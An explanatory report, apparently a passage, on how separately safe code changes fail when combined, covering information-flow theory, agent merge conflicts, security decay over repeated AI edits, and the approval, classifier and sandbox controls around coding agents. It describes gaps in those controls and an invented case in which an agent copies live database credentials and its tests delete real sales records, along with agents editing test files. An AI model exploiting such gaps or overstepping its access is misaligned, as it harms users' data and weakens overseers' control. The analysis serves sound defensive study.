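The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a test for this called noninterference. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, explain it as follows. Take any sequence of inputs *s* and delete the high inputs. The low outputs must stay the same:

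low(*s*) = low(purge(*s*))

Here low(*s*) is what low users see after the inputs *s*, and purge removes the high inputs. Low users then learn nothing about the secrets, because they would have seen the same thing without them. Noninterference is unrelated to interference between merged changes, despite the similar name.

The definition applies only to systems whose inputs fully determine their outputs. Many programs also depend on timing or chance, so Daryl McCullough extended it. Under his generalized noninterference, if you add or remove secret inputs in any possible run of the system, changing only the secret outputs must be enough to turn the result into another possible run. Users without access to secrets would see exactly the same thing in both runs. McCullough found that connecting two systems that both have this property can produce one that lacks it, a problem he addressed in *Noninterference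 and the composability of security properties* (1988).

Brackin, McCullough and colleagues give a counterexample for a closely related property, deducibility security. A system has this property if nothing a low user sees can rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

System A sends and receives secret messages and keeps a single count of both. At some point it publicly announces "stop", then announces whether the count was odd or even. This reveals nothing about the messages A received, because A also sends messages at unpredictable times, and sending one more would change the answer. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" as an input.

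When the two are connected, each receives the secret messages the other sends, and A's "stop" ends both counts. If they exchange three messages and no secret message arrives from outside, both announce "odd". If one secret message also reaches A from outside, A has counted four and B three, so A announces "even" and B announces "odd". Anyone who compares the announcements then knows that a secret message came in. The unpredictable messages hid each system's inputs when it ran alone, but now both systems count the same messages, which cancel out when the announcements are compared.

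The example depends on messages going both ways. *How and why feedback composition fails* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1996) proved that if every component satisfies generalized noninterference, only feedback between components can make the combined system violate it, so a one-way chain is safe. But feedback is common in ordinary software, where one service often sends another a request and acts on the reply.

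Brackin and colleagues trace the failure to B giving a different answer if a secret message reaches it immediately before "stop". *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) described a stricter property, restrictiveness, which rules this out and still holds when parts that have it are connected. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) compared several such properties, and *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) added another.

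| Property | What it requires | Does it survive feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized noninterference | Adding or removing secret inputs need not change what low users see | Not in general |
| Restrictiveness | A system responds to a low input in the same way whether or not a secret input came just before | Yes |
| Noninference | Deleting all secret events from a possible run leaves a possible run | Yes |
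| Separability | Secret and public activity have no effect on each other | Yes |
| Perfect security property | Low users can deduce nothing about secret activity, though they may influence it | Yes |

A security property that still holds when components are connected can be too strict for useful software. For example, separability forbids a secret log of what users with low clearance do, as McLean points out, although such a log reveals nothing to them. The perfect security property allows such a log.

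The problem also affects tools that programmers can use today, such as Jif and JSFlow. These tools enforce a weaker form of noninterference, which lets a secret affect whether a program continues or gets stuck. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs can each meet this standard but still leak a secret when they run side by side, if both keep getting turns to run.

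For example, one program displays "ready" if a secret value is 0 and otherwise runs forever without displaying anything. Another displays "done" if the value is 1 and otherwise also runs forever in silence. Each program alone either displays its message or stays silent, which the standard permits. When both run, one of the two messages always appears, and it reveals the secret. A stricter form of noninterference, which forbids leaks through a program's progress, still holds when programs that satisfy it run together.

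Combining components can also make a system more secure. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, showed that a system can have a security property that nobody proved for its components. In the simplest case, the components that handle secrets have no connection to the ones that users with low clearance can reach.

Counterexamples like these show that a proof about each component may not extend to the whole. They don't show how often real software leaks this way, because researchers design them to fail. Tests are much weaker evidence than a proof, so passing tests on each component give a team even less reason to trust a new combination.

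### Telephone features

Telephone engineers encountered this problem decades before AI models wrote code. Call waiting lets someone who is on the phone answer a second call. Call forwarding can send callers to another number when the line is busy. Each works well alone. If a customer has both and a second call arrives during the first, the exchange must either alert the customer or forward the call. Depending on the design, the outcome may vary from one call to the next.

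Engineers call this feature interaction. It became a research field with its own workshop series, which began in 1992. Its consequences range from small annoyances to life-threatening failures.

A feature interaction can break a security rule too. Suppose a company blocks calls from its phones to a premium-rate number. An employee calls a friend whose phone forwards to that number. The blocking feature checks the number the employee dialled, which is allowed, and forwarding then connects the call to the blocked number.

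Unlike the permission cache fault, the call-waiting conflict has no obviously correct outcome. Everyone would agree that Dana should lose her access, so a test could detect that fault if someone thought to write it. A test can also reveal the call-waiting conflict, but someone still has to decide which feature should take priority when the second call arrives. An agent that adds one of the features may make that decision without anyone noticing there was a choice.

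### Three packaging settings that exposed source code

A leak in March 2026 involved settings rather than program logic. On 31 March, a security researcher noticed that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, which Anthropic distributes as an npm package, contained a 59.8 MB source map. A source map links the finished program back to the code developers wrote, to help them trace errors. This one contained the original code itself, about 512,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files.

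Xie (2026), in *VibeGuard*, describes how three files can combine to produce such a leak. One of them is a file that doesn't exist.

| File | State | Why it looks acceptable alone |
|---|---|---|
| tsconfig.json | Turns on source maps | Developers use them to find errors |
| package.json | Has no list of files to publish | The list is optional |
| .npmignore, a list of files to leave out | Missing | A project with nothing private may not need one |

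With source maps on and neither list in place, the map can end up in the public package. A reviewer is unlikely to notice a file that nobody wrote, and functional tests, dependency scanners and tools that search code for passwords don't check the package for extra files. To catch it, someone would have had to list the contents of the finished package before publishing. According to Xie, a known bug in Bun, another tool involved, made the leak worse by producing source maps in versions meant for customers.

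Settings can also become unsafe without anyone editing them. For example, a list of files to leave out may be complete when an agent writes it, but it won't cover a new kind of private file that the project starts producing later.

Xie built a scanner, also called VibeGuard, that runs just before publication and inspects what the package would contain. Xie tested it on eight invented projects, seven with planted flaws. One project copied the conditions of the Claude Code leak. The scanner found every type of planted flaw, with 17 correct detections and 2 false alarms. It blocked all seven flawed projects and passed the clean one. Since Xie designed both the scanner and the projects, the results show that a check at this stage can work, but not how well it would perform on real software. Xie calls the detection rate an upper bound.

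The incident is weaker evidence about AI-generated code. Claude Code's lead developer had said that the tool wrote all of his contributions, and Xie treats the leak as an example of vibe coding gone wrong. That doesn't show that a model wrote the packaging settings, and people can easily make the same mistake. Xie argues that models are prone to it because users tell them what to build but rarely what to leave out, and because tests give no feedback on packaging. This is plausible, but the experiment tested only the scanner.

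Another study provides some evidence that agents leave flaws in supporting files. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 cases in which an agent's code passed the initial checks but failed to achieve the security purpose of the task. In 52 of them, the agent introduced a new vulnerability. Some of these were in configuration files, build scripts and test code that the agent had created. A build script can be unsafe by itself, so the 52 cases are not a count of unsafe combinations.

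### What is specific to AI

Human teams make all of these mistakes too. If AI changes how often they occur per line of code, as opposed to how much code is written, the reason is probably what an agent knows when it makes a change.

Agents may know less than human developers about unwritten assumptions. The developer who added the cache may remember months later why every revocation has to go through one function, or may mention it to the colleague who is planning the bulk button. An agent usually has only the request, the code and any notes the team has written. *PRECEPT* (2026) describes how agents introduce vulnerabilities without an attacker, when they lack security knowledge, overlook it or misapply it. Better training may fix some of that, but an agent can know that outdated cache entries are dangerous and still not know that this service has a cache.

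However, an agent can search every file for the name of the permissions table and read the results in a few minutes. If the cache is already there, the agent has a good chance of finding it. It may do better than many people would, since a new employee might never read most of a large code base and the people who remember the cache may have left.

This reply is strong where an assumption leaves a trace in the code, but weaker where the code shows only a pattern. Before change B, every revocation in the file-sharing service went through one function. An agent could see that, but not whether anything depended on it or whether nobody had yet needed another way. An experienced colleague might know. Similarly, an agent can't tell from a file's absence whether someone left it out on purpose.

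Agents can also introduce flaws when they read more code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested five agents, and all of them copied vulnerabilities from code already in the project. Asking the agents to follow the project's conventions made the effect stronger, and warning them against copying bugs did not remove it. In an average of 69.9% of later code reviews, the agents identified the vulnerabilities they had introduced, so they often had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it while writing.

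That result is a good reason to have an agent review each change as a separate step, but it may not carry over to faults that come from combining code. A reviewer can see a copied vulnerability in the new code, but in the permission cache case the reviewer has to compare the two pieces, because each looks correct alone.

Researchers could test whether agents cause more of these faults than people by giving both the same changes to make in the same code base, with the same undocumented assumptions, and counting the broken invariants. Without such a comparison, agents may plausibly be worse at respecting assumptions that exist only in people's memories and better at respecting those they can find by searching.

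Searching the code also can't reveal changes that another agent is still making. If two agents start from the same version, and one adds the cache while the other adds the bulk button, neither will find the other's work in its own copy. Two developers at neighbouring desks might have the same problem, but each would probably know what the other was working on. The agents would know only if someone had set them up to share their plans.

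## What happens when agents change the same program in parallel or repeatedly

Researchers have begun to measure how often changes that agents make in parallel work separately but fail when combined. They have also followed single programs through many rounds of AI edits, where each edit has to work with all the earlier ones.

### What a clean merge guarantees

Git, the most common version-control system, joins two branches with a three-way merge. It finds the last version the branches share and compares each branch with it line by line. If only one branch changed a passage, Git keeps the change. If both changed the same passage differently, or one deleted a file that the other edited, Git reports a conflict and someone has to resolve it.

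*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) calls this a textual conflict and describes two other kinds of conflict that a merge doesn't reveal.

| Kind of conflict | Example | When it becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | Two agents rewrite the same line of a price calculation | During the merge |
| Build | One agent adds a required argument to a function, and the other adds a call without it | When a compiler or static analyser checks the merged code |
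| Semantic | One agent adds a permission cache, and the other adds a button that bypasses it | When a test or a user triggers the fault |

Git finds only textual conflicts because it compares lines without analysing what they do. It treats a function in one file and a call to that function in another as unrelated lines. For many languages, a compiler finds build conflicts soon after the merge. Python doesn't check calls before a program runs, so such a conflict can stay hidden until the program runs the faulty line.

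Semantic conflict is harder to define, because a definition seems to require knowing what each developer wanted. *RefFilter* (Lira, Borba and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing values from four versions of a program, all run from the same starting conditions: the base version (B), the version with only the left change (L), the version with only the right change (R), and the merged version (M). *V*(B), *V*(L), *V*(R) and *V*(M) are the values that one variable, or some other piece of the program's state, has after each run. The changes interfere if any row of this table applies.

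| Type of interference | Condition | Example values: B, L, R, M |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent updates | *V*(B), *V*(L) and *V*(R) all differ | 100, 90, 80, any value |
| Non-preserving integration | One change alters the value, and the merged version doesn't keep that result | 100, 100, 80, 100 |
| Emergent divergence | *V*(B) = *V*(L) = *V*(R), but *V*(M) differs | 100, 100, 100, 80 |

This definition also covers harmless cases. Suppose one change adds 10% tax to a price of 100 and the other applies a 20% discount. The price is 100 with neither change, 110 with only the tax, 80 with only the discount and 88 with both. The changes interfere under the definition, although 88 is what the shop wanted. To count only failures, researchers need a statement of correct behaviour, and in practice they use tests.

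### Changes that pass alone and fail together

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) presents STALE, a benchmark built around such tests. The paper's opening example is similar to the permission cache but uses prices. After a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the merged service still returns 100, which is the non-preserving case in the table.

STALE runs the same tests on each change alone and on both together. If *F*(A) and *F*(B) are the sets of tests that fail with each change alone, and *F*(AB) is the set that fails after the merge, the measure of interference is

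Δ = |*F*(AB) \ (*F*(A) ∪ *F*(B))|

Δ is the number of tests that fail only when the changes are combined. If three tests fail after the merge and one of them already failed with change A alone, Δ is 2. The researchers merge the exact changes they tested individually, so differences between two attempts by the same agent can't affect the result. Several failing tests may have the same cause, so Δ doesn't count separate faults.

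To get realistic tasks, Xia and colleagues collected 685 merged pull requests from Django and paired those that edited at least one common source file, which gave 4,262 candidate pairs. They kept the 417 pairs in which both human changes applied to the same starting version and merged without a textual conflict, and each request's tests failed before its change and passed after it.

Agents then solved the two tasks in each pair separately, and the researchers merged the results. Across 834 runs with a GPT-5-class model in two agent programs, only one showed interference, in a single test.

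Two grading errors made the first count much higher. Some agents had edited the test files, so the intended tests did not always apply in the same way. The researchers had also tested each change alone on only its own task's tests, but the merged version on both tasks' tests. Suppose change B breaks one of task A's tests. The failure first shows up after the merge and looks like interference, although B breaks that test with or without A. Once the researchers discarded the agents' test edits and ran both tasks' tests every time, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared. A team counting such faults in its own code could easily make the same mistakes.

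In a separate experiment, researchers designed tasks to conflict. They chose 12 of Django's helper functions and wrote scripts that either renamed each one, added a required argument or changed the type of value it returned. GPT-5.5, working from the old version, wrote a new function that called the helper. In one task, the script renamed phone2numeric, which turns letters in a phone number into digits, to phone_to_numeric. The agent's function passed its tests alone and merged without a merge conflict, but it crashed afterward because it still called the old name.

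With three attempts at each task, 105 of 108 runs (97%) failed in this way. When the agent first received a short message describing the other change, 89 of 108 runs (82%) succeeded. Some of the others failed because the agent edited the helper itself, causing a textual conflict. Among runs that merged cleanly, 93% succeeded.

Xia and colleagues generated the message from the script that made the change, so it was complete and correct. Agents working at the same time could often share only a plan or a half-finished change, and the researchers did not test whether that would help as much.

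### Why one run in 834 and 105 in 108 are compatible

In the constructed tasks, one change removes something the other needs. An agent that can't see that change almost always fails because it has no way to know the new name. The Django pairs test how often two tasks from a project's reviewed history clash. They almost never do, probably because developers made the changes compatible before merging them. The original human changes also passed the tests when combined.

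The figure of 1 in 834 may also be too low, even for reviewed work. A run could count as interference only if each agent first solved its own task, and Xia and colleagues don't report how many of the 834 runs met this condition. The tests also came from the individual pull requests, so they mostly check one feature at a time. STALE could therefore miss a fault like the permission-cache one, which passes both authors' tests after the merge.

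The 97% is limited in a different way, because the constructed tasks show that agents miss changes they can't see, but not how often this causes a security fault that goes unnoticed. In a compiled language, a renamed function or a missing argument is a build conflict, and the compiler would reject the merged code at once. In Python, it causes a crash that any test of the new function will reveal, whereas an outdated permission causes no crash.

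Neither figure estimates the rate in unreviewed work, where nobody has yet made the changes compatible. The tests check whether features work, so the figures don't measure security faults either.

### Conflicts among agents' pull requests

Parallel work by agents is already common. Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in 2,807 public GitHub projects, in data from December 2024 to July 2025. For 79.4% of these pull requests, another agent-written one was open in the same project at the same time. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from separate runs of the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex.

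The researchers then took one overlapping pair from each of 747 projects and tried to merge the two requests with each other in Git. The merge could run for 716 pairs. Textual conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 pairs from the same product (19.8%) and 48 of 115 pairs from different products (41.7%). Many conflicts involved more than edits to the same lines. In 26.8% of the conflict reports, one agent had deleted or moved a file that the other had changed, and in 15.1% both had created the same file with different contents.

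Mixing products may not be the reason that the conflict rate doubled for pairs from different products. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), the same three researchers reanalyzed the data. In 60 projects that had both kinds of pair, the conflict rate was 28.3% for pairs from the same product and 43.3% for pairs from different products. A gap at least this large would arise about 8% of the time if the kind of pair made no difference, so the researchers no longer claim that mixing products causes more conflicts.

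In the same study, 79 of the 167 conflicts arose between requests that had edited no file in common. This happens because branches can start at different times. Suppose agent A starts on Monday and edits the login file. On Tuesday someone else rewrites that file in the main version, and on Wednesday agent B starts from that version and edits only the billing file. B's branch contains Tuesday's rewrite, so merging A with B produces a conflict in the login file. Some of these requests might have conflicted with the main version anyway, but it is unclear from the data how many. A team that checks only whether two agents edited the same files would miss nearly half the conflicts in this sample.

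Agents can also duplicate work without editing the same file. Among 6,945 pairs of requests with nearly identical titles, 79.6% had no edited files in common. For example, if two agents each write a rule for who may download a report, the project could end up with contradictory rules but no textual conflict.

Textual conflicts are the least worrying kind for security because they stop the merge. Hidden semantic conflicts would be among the roughly 80% of same-product pairs that merged cleanly, and neither paper built or tested the merged code. Resolving a textual conflict can also create untested code. In a pilot with 162 conflicts, Subramanian and colleagues compared 1,469 conflicting passages with the code that the projects eventually contained. Keeping one side or joining both reproduced the final code for 76.2% of the passages. The final code for the rest was different, so neither agent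 had tested it as part of its own change.

### Subagents that share a workspace

Some products let a main agent divide a job among subagents that work at the same time in the same folder. These subagents can read each other's files as they go, unlike agents on separate branches. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent on tasks that required building a whole program or library. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

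The researchers saved the code every few minutes and tested each saved version to see when working features broke. In the long runs, code written by several agents broke more often and more severely than code written by one. In 15 of the 22 breaks they could trace, an agent had edited code that every input passes through, usually by adding an error check that also rejected valid input.

One run involved rebuilding solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity. The main agent added a check that rejected any quoted text followed by a line break. Every line that imports another file ends that way, so programs with imports stopped compiling. The agent then ran 27 tests of its own, all on one-line programs, and all passed. In 14 of the 15 breaks of this kind, the agent tested its edit, but not with an input that the edit had broken.

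An agent can do lasting damage when it edits another agent's code. In 7 of the 70 runs in which subagents wrote code, Lyu and colleagues found 12 cases where the main agent edited a subagent's module and at least five previously passing tests then failed. In total, 197 tests stopped passing after these edits, and 108 of them never passed again. The study doesn't report how many of the main agent's edits to subagents' modules were harmless, so the chance that any one edit causes such a loss is unknown.

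Subagents also made incorrect assumptions about each other's modules. In another run, one subagent called another's module with an argument that the module didn't accept. The error broke 34 tests until a third subagent fixed it 80 minutes later.

Two of the 30 long multi-agent runs ended with a program that couldn't build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs. This is only weak evidence that using multiple agents matters, because if it made no difference, both failures would fall among the multi-agent runs about 19% of the time.

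All of these are functional tests, and the changes that broke a program typically made it too strict. An edit that makes a program too permissive could be harder to notice because, as with the invoice page, every legitimate request still works.

### Security over repeated edits

Single agents also broke working code. In the researchers' long runs, edits to shared code caused 15 of the 27 breaks they could trace. An agent revising a program alone still has to preserve conditions established in earlier rounds, perhaps in a conversation it can no longer access.

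*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) describes an early test of how repeated revision affects security. GPT-4o revised ten C and Java programs ten times with each of four prompt styles, producing 400 versions. Nobody reviewed the code between rounds. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. The average number of vulnerabilities of all kinds per program rose from 2.1 in the early rounds to 6.2 in the late ones.

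When prompts asked for better security, only 27% of rounds brought a net improvement, mostly among the first three. Later rounds tended to add subtler flaws that outweighed the gains. More complex code also had more vulnerabilities, so part of the increase may have come simply from the programs growing.

The 400 versions are a smaller sample than they appear, because they form 40 sequences from only ten starting programs and each version inherits flaws from the one before. The model used, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. A team that reviewed the code between rounds might also have caught many of the flaws.

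*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports broadly similar results from a larger experiment with the same model, GPT-4o. In 43.7% of the 96 edit sequences, the program had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than it had originally. When prompts explicitly asked for stronger security, the share was 28.6%.

Chen and colleagues also tried rejecting any edit that introduced a new static-analysis warning. With this filter, the share of sequences with a hidden loss, such as a deleted input check that triggers no warning, rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. They attribute the rise to static analysis missing deleted protections. That explains why the filter lets these losses through, but not why they became more common. Part of the rise could come from how hidden losses are defined, since only losses that trigger no warning count, and the filter removes edits that trigger one.

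In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) ran what they call a conceptual replication of the 2025 experiment with a different kind of code. They studied Terraform files, which describe the servers, storage and permissions a company wants from a cloud provider. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote files for 458 requests under various settings. After each version, the model received a list of errors and failed security checks to repair, for up to five rounds. This produced 5,968 sequences of versions.

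In 13.8% of the sequences, at least one security check that had passed in one round failed in the next. Under a stricter count, the figure was 3.3%. Agyekum and Santos prefer the lower figure and regard most of the difference as a measurement error. Both counts have a flaw, because one check can apply to several parts of a file:

- Suppose one storage area is encrypted, another is not, and a repair changes neither. The looser count still records a loss, because the encryption check passed somewhere before and fails somewhere afterwards.
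- Suppose both areas are encrypted and a repair removes encryption from one. The stricter count records no loss, because the check still passes for the other area.

The second case is a real security loss, so the true share probably lies between 3.3% and 13.8%.

Repair still helped overall. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% in the first version to 83.1% after three rounds, although the mix of files changed as finished ones dropped out. The average peaked at 83.4% after the fourth round and fell to 82.6% after the fifth. By the looser count, 36.6% of the lost checks later passed again, usually in the next round.

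This neither confirms nor refutes the 2025 result, because the two experiments measured different things. The 37.6% in the 2025 experiment is growth in the number of critical vulnerabilities, while the 13.8% is the share of sequences that lost at least one check. The Terraform models also received the results of the security checks that the researchers used to score them. That feedback may have turned a worsening trend into an improving one, but no experiment has compared models with and without specific security feedback on the same code. Both Terraform models were already available in December 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current agents.

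The Terraform results suggest that protections can disappear when the model reorganizes a file. Rounds with a lost check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other rounds. In 79% of the rounds with a lost check, the model had added, removed or replaced whole blocks, sometimes losing security settings from the old ones. This looks like a new edit interfering with an old protection. Many of the vulnerabilities in the GPT-4o experiments may be simpler, such as a new function that would be unsafe in any program, but neither experiment separates these from vulnerabilities caused by interference.

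### How often this happens in practice

The experiments show that changes that work separately can fail together and that agents often don't notice. The experiments don't measure how often this happens in everyday development. The rate of security failures depends on how many pairs of changes merge cleanly, how many of those then fail together, and how many of the failures break a security rule. Xu and colleagues provide a rough figure only for clean merges. In public projects up to mid-2025, about 80% of pairs from the same product merged cleanly.

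A project with 100 open changes has 4,950 pairs of changes. If 7.4% of those pairs edit a common file, the share Subramanian and colleagues found across 577,045 pairs, that makes about 365 pairs. We would expect fewer than one failure among them at the rate for reviewed Django work, one in 834, but about 350 at the rate for the constructed tasks. The rate for everyday work is probably much closer to the Django rate, since few pairs that share a file involve a breaking change, but nobody has measured it.

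Xia and colleagues propose studying records of parallel agents' work from before anyone reviews or repairs it. The records would need to include the shared starting version, each agent's separate change and the steps in between. Researchers could then merge and test the changes, including in groups of three or more, which STALE leaves out. Companies that run many agents may already have much of this data. Counting security faults would also require tests that attempt actions the rules forbid.

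## What changes when generated code runs before anyone reads it

A merge combined the permission cache with the bulk button. A coding agent also combines code much earlier, while it works. It may run dozens of commands before anyone reviews the finished change, and each command runs on a machine that earlier commands have modified.

### The write-and-run loop

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command or a short program, and software called a runtime executes it on a laptop or a server and returns the output, such as a result or an error message. The agent software adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next command or program.

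Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a sales report has stopped working. The details here are invented.

1. The agent runs the report and gets an error about a missing package.
2. It installs the package and runs the report again. Now the report is empty, because a settings file points to a test database with no sales in it.
3. It finds the address and password of the live database in another file and copies them into the settings file. The report works.
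4. The next day, the developer asks for automated tests. The agent writes tests that empty the sales table before each run, so that every test starts from the same point. It runs them, and they delete the company's sales records.

The tests deleted real data because they used the same settings file as the report, and that file pointed to the live database. Emptying a table before a test is normal practice and does no harm to a test database, and the report could safely use the live database because it only reads data.

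Several kinds of things can outlast the command that created them.

| What stays | How later code inherits it |
|---|---|
| Files | A later program reads them, or runs them if they contain code |
| Installed packages | A later program that imports the package runs whatever version is there |
| Environment settings | Programs that start later use them to decide, for example, which database to open |
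| Credentials, such as passwords and keys | A later program can do whatever the credential allows |
| Programs still running | A server that the agent started for one test keeps accepting requests |

The model's own record often doesn't last as long. If step 4 happens in a new conversation, the agent starts without the text of step 3, but the settings file still contains the live address.

How much persists between runs depends on the product. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a service in which Claude runs code in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. The container has no internet access, so Claude can't install packages from outside. Each request gets a new container unless the developer asks for an earlier one, which remains available for up to 30 days. A reused container still has its files and, in newer versions, can also keep the values of Python variables.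 On a developer's own laptop, changes remain until someone undoes them.

An agent can also rely on state that did not persist. Anthropic warns that when Claude has both this container and a tool for running commands elsewhere, it sometimes acts as if the two shared files and variables.

Some persistence is deliberate. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* recommends letting agents save intermediate results to files, so they can resume a task, and save working code as functions for later use. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. Reusing a function saves effort, but the function may rely on something that was true only of the first task, such as clean input.

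### Why approving commands one at a time is not enough

Let *s* be the state of the machine, meaning its files, settings, credentials and everything else that persists. If *a* and *b* are commands, *a*(*s*) is the state after running *a*. Someone who judges each command separately in effect checks *a*(*s*) and *b*(*s*). But if *a* runs first, the machine ends up in the state

*b*(*a*(*s*))

which neither check covered. In the sales example, *a* is the change to the settings file and *b* is the test run. Each is harmless from the starting state. Running *b* and then *a* is harmless too, because the tests then empty the test database. Only *a* followed by *b* deletes the sales records.

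A July 2026 study of coding agents found that individually harmless commands can become dangerous through the operating-system state they share.

Approving commands one at a time can work under a stricter rule. The approver chooses an invariant and allows only commands that would preserve it in any state where it holds. If the invariant holds at the start, it holds after any sequence of approved commands. For the sales database, a suitable invariant would be "no program started from this folder can change live data". The approver would then refuse the edit in step 3, even though that edit damages nothing.

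This rule is hard to follow because someone has to think of the invariant beforehand, and the approver has to know enough about the machine to tell whether a command preserves it. For example, the command in step 4 runs the tests, and it looks the same whether the settings file points to the test database or the live one.

Some checks in Claude Code take the machine's state into account. According to Anthropic, its automatic reviewer by default blocks a command that deletes a whole folder if the folder's name is in a variable whose value the reviewer can't find in the conversation. The agent can resubmit the command with the actual path. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code also checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer. These checks cover a few well-known cases, and a developer would have to write a separate one for the sales database.

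### What current products run without asking

Claude Code used to ask before every file edit and every shell command. That made it hard to start a long task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and some developers responded by turning the checks off altogether. By November 2026, most sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor started in auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the developer. Anthropic describes the order in which Claude Code decides, leaving aside some exceptions:

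1. The developer's own rules come first. They can allow an action, forbid it or require a question.
2. Claude Code allows the agent to read files and to edit files in the project folder, apart from a list of protected ones.
3. The classifier reviews almost everything else. By default it blocks actions such as running code straight from a download, deploying to production and sending sensitive data outside.
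4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

Under these rules, both of the steps that deleted the sales records might run without review. The edit in step 3 goes ahead because it changes an ordinary settings file in the project folder. Many developers have a rule allowing the command that runs their tests, and a narrow rule like that stays in force in auto mode. Without such a rule, the classifier would review the test run along with the developer's messages and the agent's earlier edits, so it might detect the live address.

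The classifier doesn't receive the contents of files the agent read or the output of commands. Anthropic leaves these out so that hostile text in them can't manipulate the classifier directly. As a result, the classifier also has less information about the state of the machine, which matters when, for example, the output of an earlier command is the only evidence that an address belongs to the live database.

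The protected files include those that run when a terminal opens, package manager settings, and Git's folder. They warrant extra care because an edit to one can affect programs that the developer starts much later. But no general list can include every file that some application reads when it starts.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on limiting what commands can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, describes a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts where commands can write and whether they can use the network, and an approval policy that determines when Codex has to ask. In the usual setting for projects under version control, Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, but asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Teams can have a reviewing agent answer these requests, but it considers only actions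 that need approval, so actions that stay inside the sandbox get no extra review.

With the network off, the tests in step 4 couldn't have reached a database on another server. But the report in step 3 needs the network. If the developer turned on network access for the whole project to fix the report, the tests have it too.

| Setting | What runs without a person's approval |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading files in the project folder and commands that only read |
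| Claude Code, accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, including deletion, in the project folder |
| Claude Code, auto | Most actions, unless the classifier blocks them |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Nearly everything; Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments |
| Codex, Auto preset | Edits and commands in the project folder, with the network off |
| Codex, full access | Everything, with no sandbox |

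None of these settings requires a person to read the code. Even in Manual mode, a developer may approve a command such as "python report.py", which shows the script's name but not the 200 lines it runs. A developer who hasn't opened the file has approved those lines without reading them.

A limit stated in conversation can be lost as the conversation grows. If a developer tells Claude not to deploy until she has reviewed the work, the classifier treats this as a reason to block a deployment. It checks the conversation for the instruction each time it reviews an action. When the conversation becomes too long for the model to take in, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary. This leaves files and credentials from the same conversation in place, but Anthropic warns that it can remove the instruction, and recommends a written rule for a firm guarantee.

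### One program that calls many tools

In the simplest kind of agent, the model calls one tool, reads the result and then decides what to do next. Many products now let the model write a program that makes all the calls. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking which of 20 employees have gone over budget. With separate calls, the model would make 20 requests and read thousands of expense items. Instead it writes one script, which runs as follows:

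1. The script starts in a container and calls a tool, such as a search of one employee's expenses.
2. The script pauses while the developer's system runs the search.
3. The result goes to the script, which continues with the next employee. The model doesn't receive it.
4. When the script ends, the model receives only its final output, here a short list of names.

The main advantage is lower cost, since the model reads much less text. Anthropic reports that, in a test of project-management tasks with 75 tools, this method cut billed input text by about 38% without changing accuracy. On customer-service tasks with only one or two calls per turn, it cost about 8% more. Varda and Pai also argue in *Code Mode* that models are better at writing code than at calling tools directly, because their training data contains a lot of real code and few tool calls. Their employer, the internet infrastructure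 company Cloudflare, offers the method to developers, and Docker's *Code Mode* is a similar feature.

The method also removes the points where a model or person would check an intermediate result. Suppose the script deletes the files of customers whose accounts are closed. There should be three such customers, but a fault in the database marks 3,000 accounts as closed. With separate calls, the model would have received the list of 3,000 before deleting anything, and it might have stopped. The script deletes the files of all 3,000 customers without pausing. It could stop if it found more than ten customers, but only if the model wrote that check in advance.

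Products differ in whether they review the calls inside such a program. In Claude Code's version, the classifier reviews the program once before it runs and doesn't review the calls the program makes. A developer can still set rules that forbid particular calls, although Anthropic cautions that Claude can write a shell command in a form the rules don't match. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent, each call still goes through the usual policies and approvals, according to OpenClaw's *Code mode*.

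Neither method is clearly safer. A reviewer who has the whole program can see that it reads from one tool and writes to another, which a check on individual calls could miss. But the reviewer doesn't know what data the program will find, such as the 3,000 closed accounts. A check on each call has the actual values, though it may treat every deletion as routine. A product could do both, but it would lose some of the speed that made the method attractive.

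### Why there is often no version to review

A pull request stays the same while a colleague reads it, so the version she approves is the one that later runs. A program that a model writes to answer one request runs before anyone reads it, and its text depends on the request, the tools available and the outputs so far. The system that Varda and Pai describe runs each piece of code in a new isolated environment, which starts in a few milliseconds, and discards the environment afterward.

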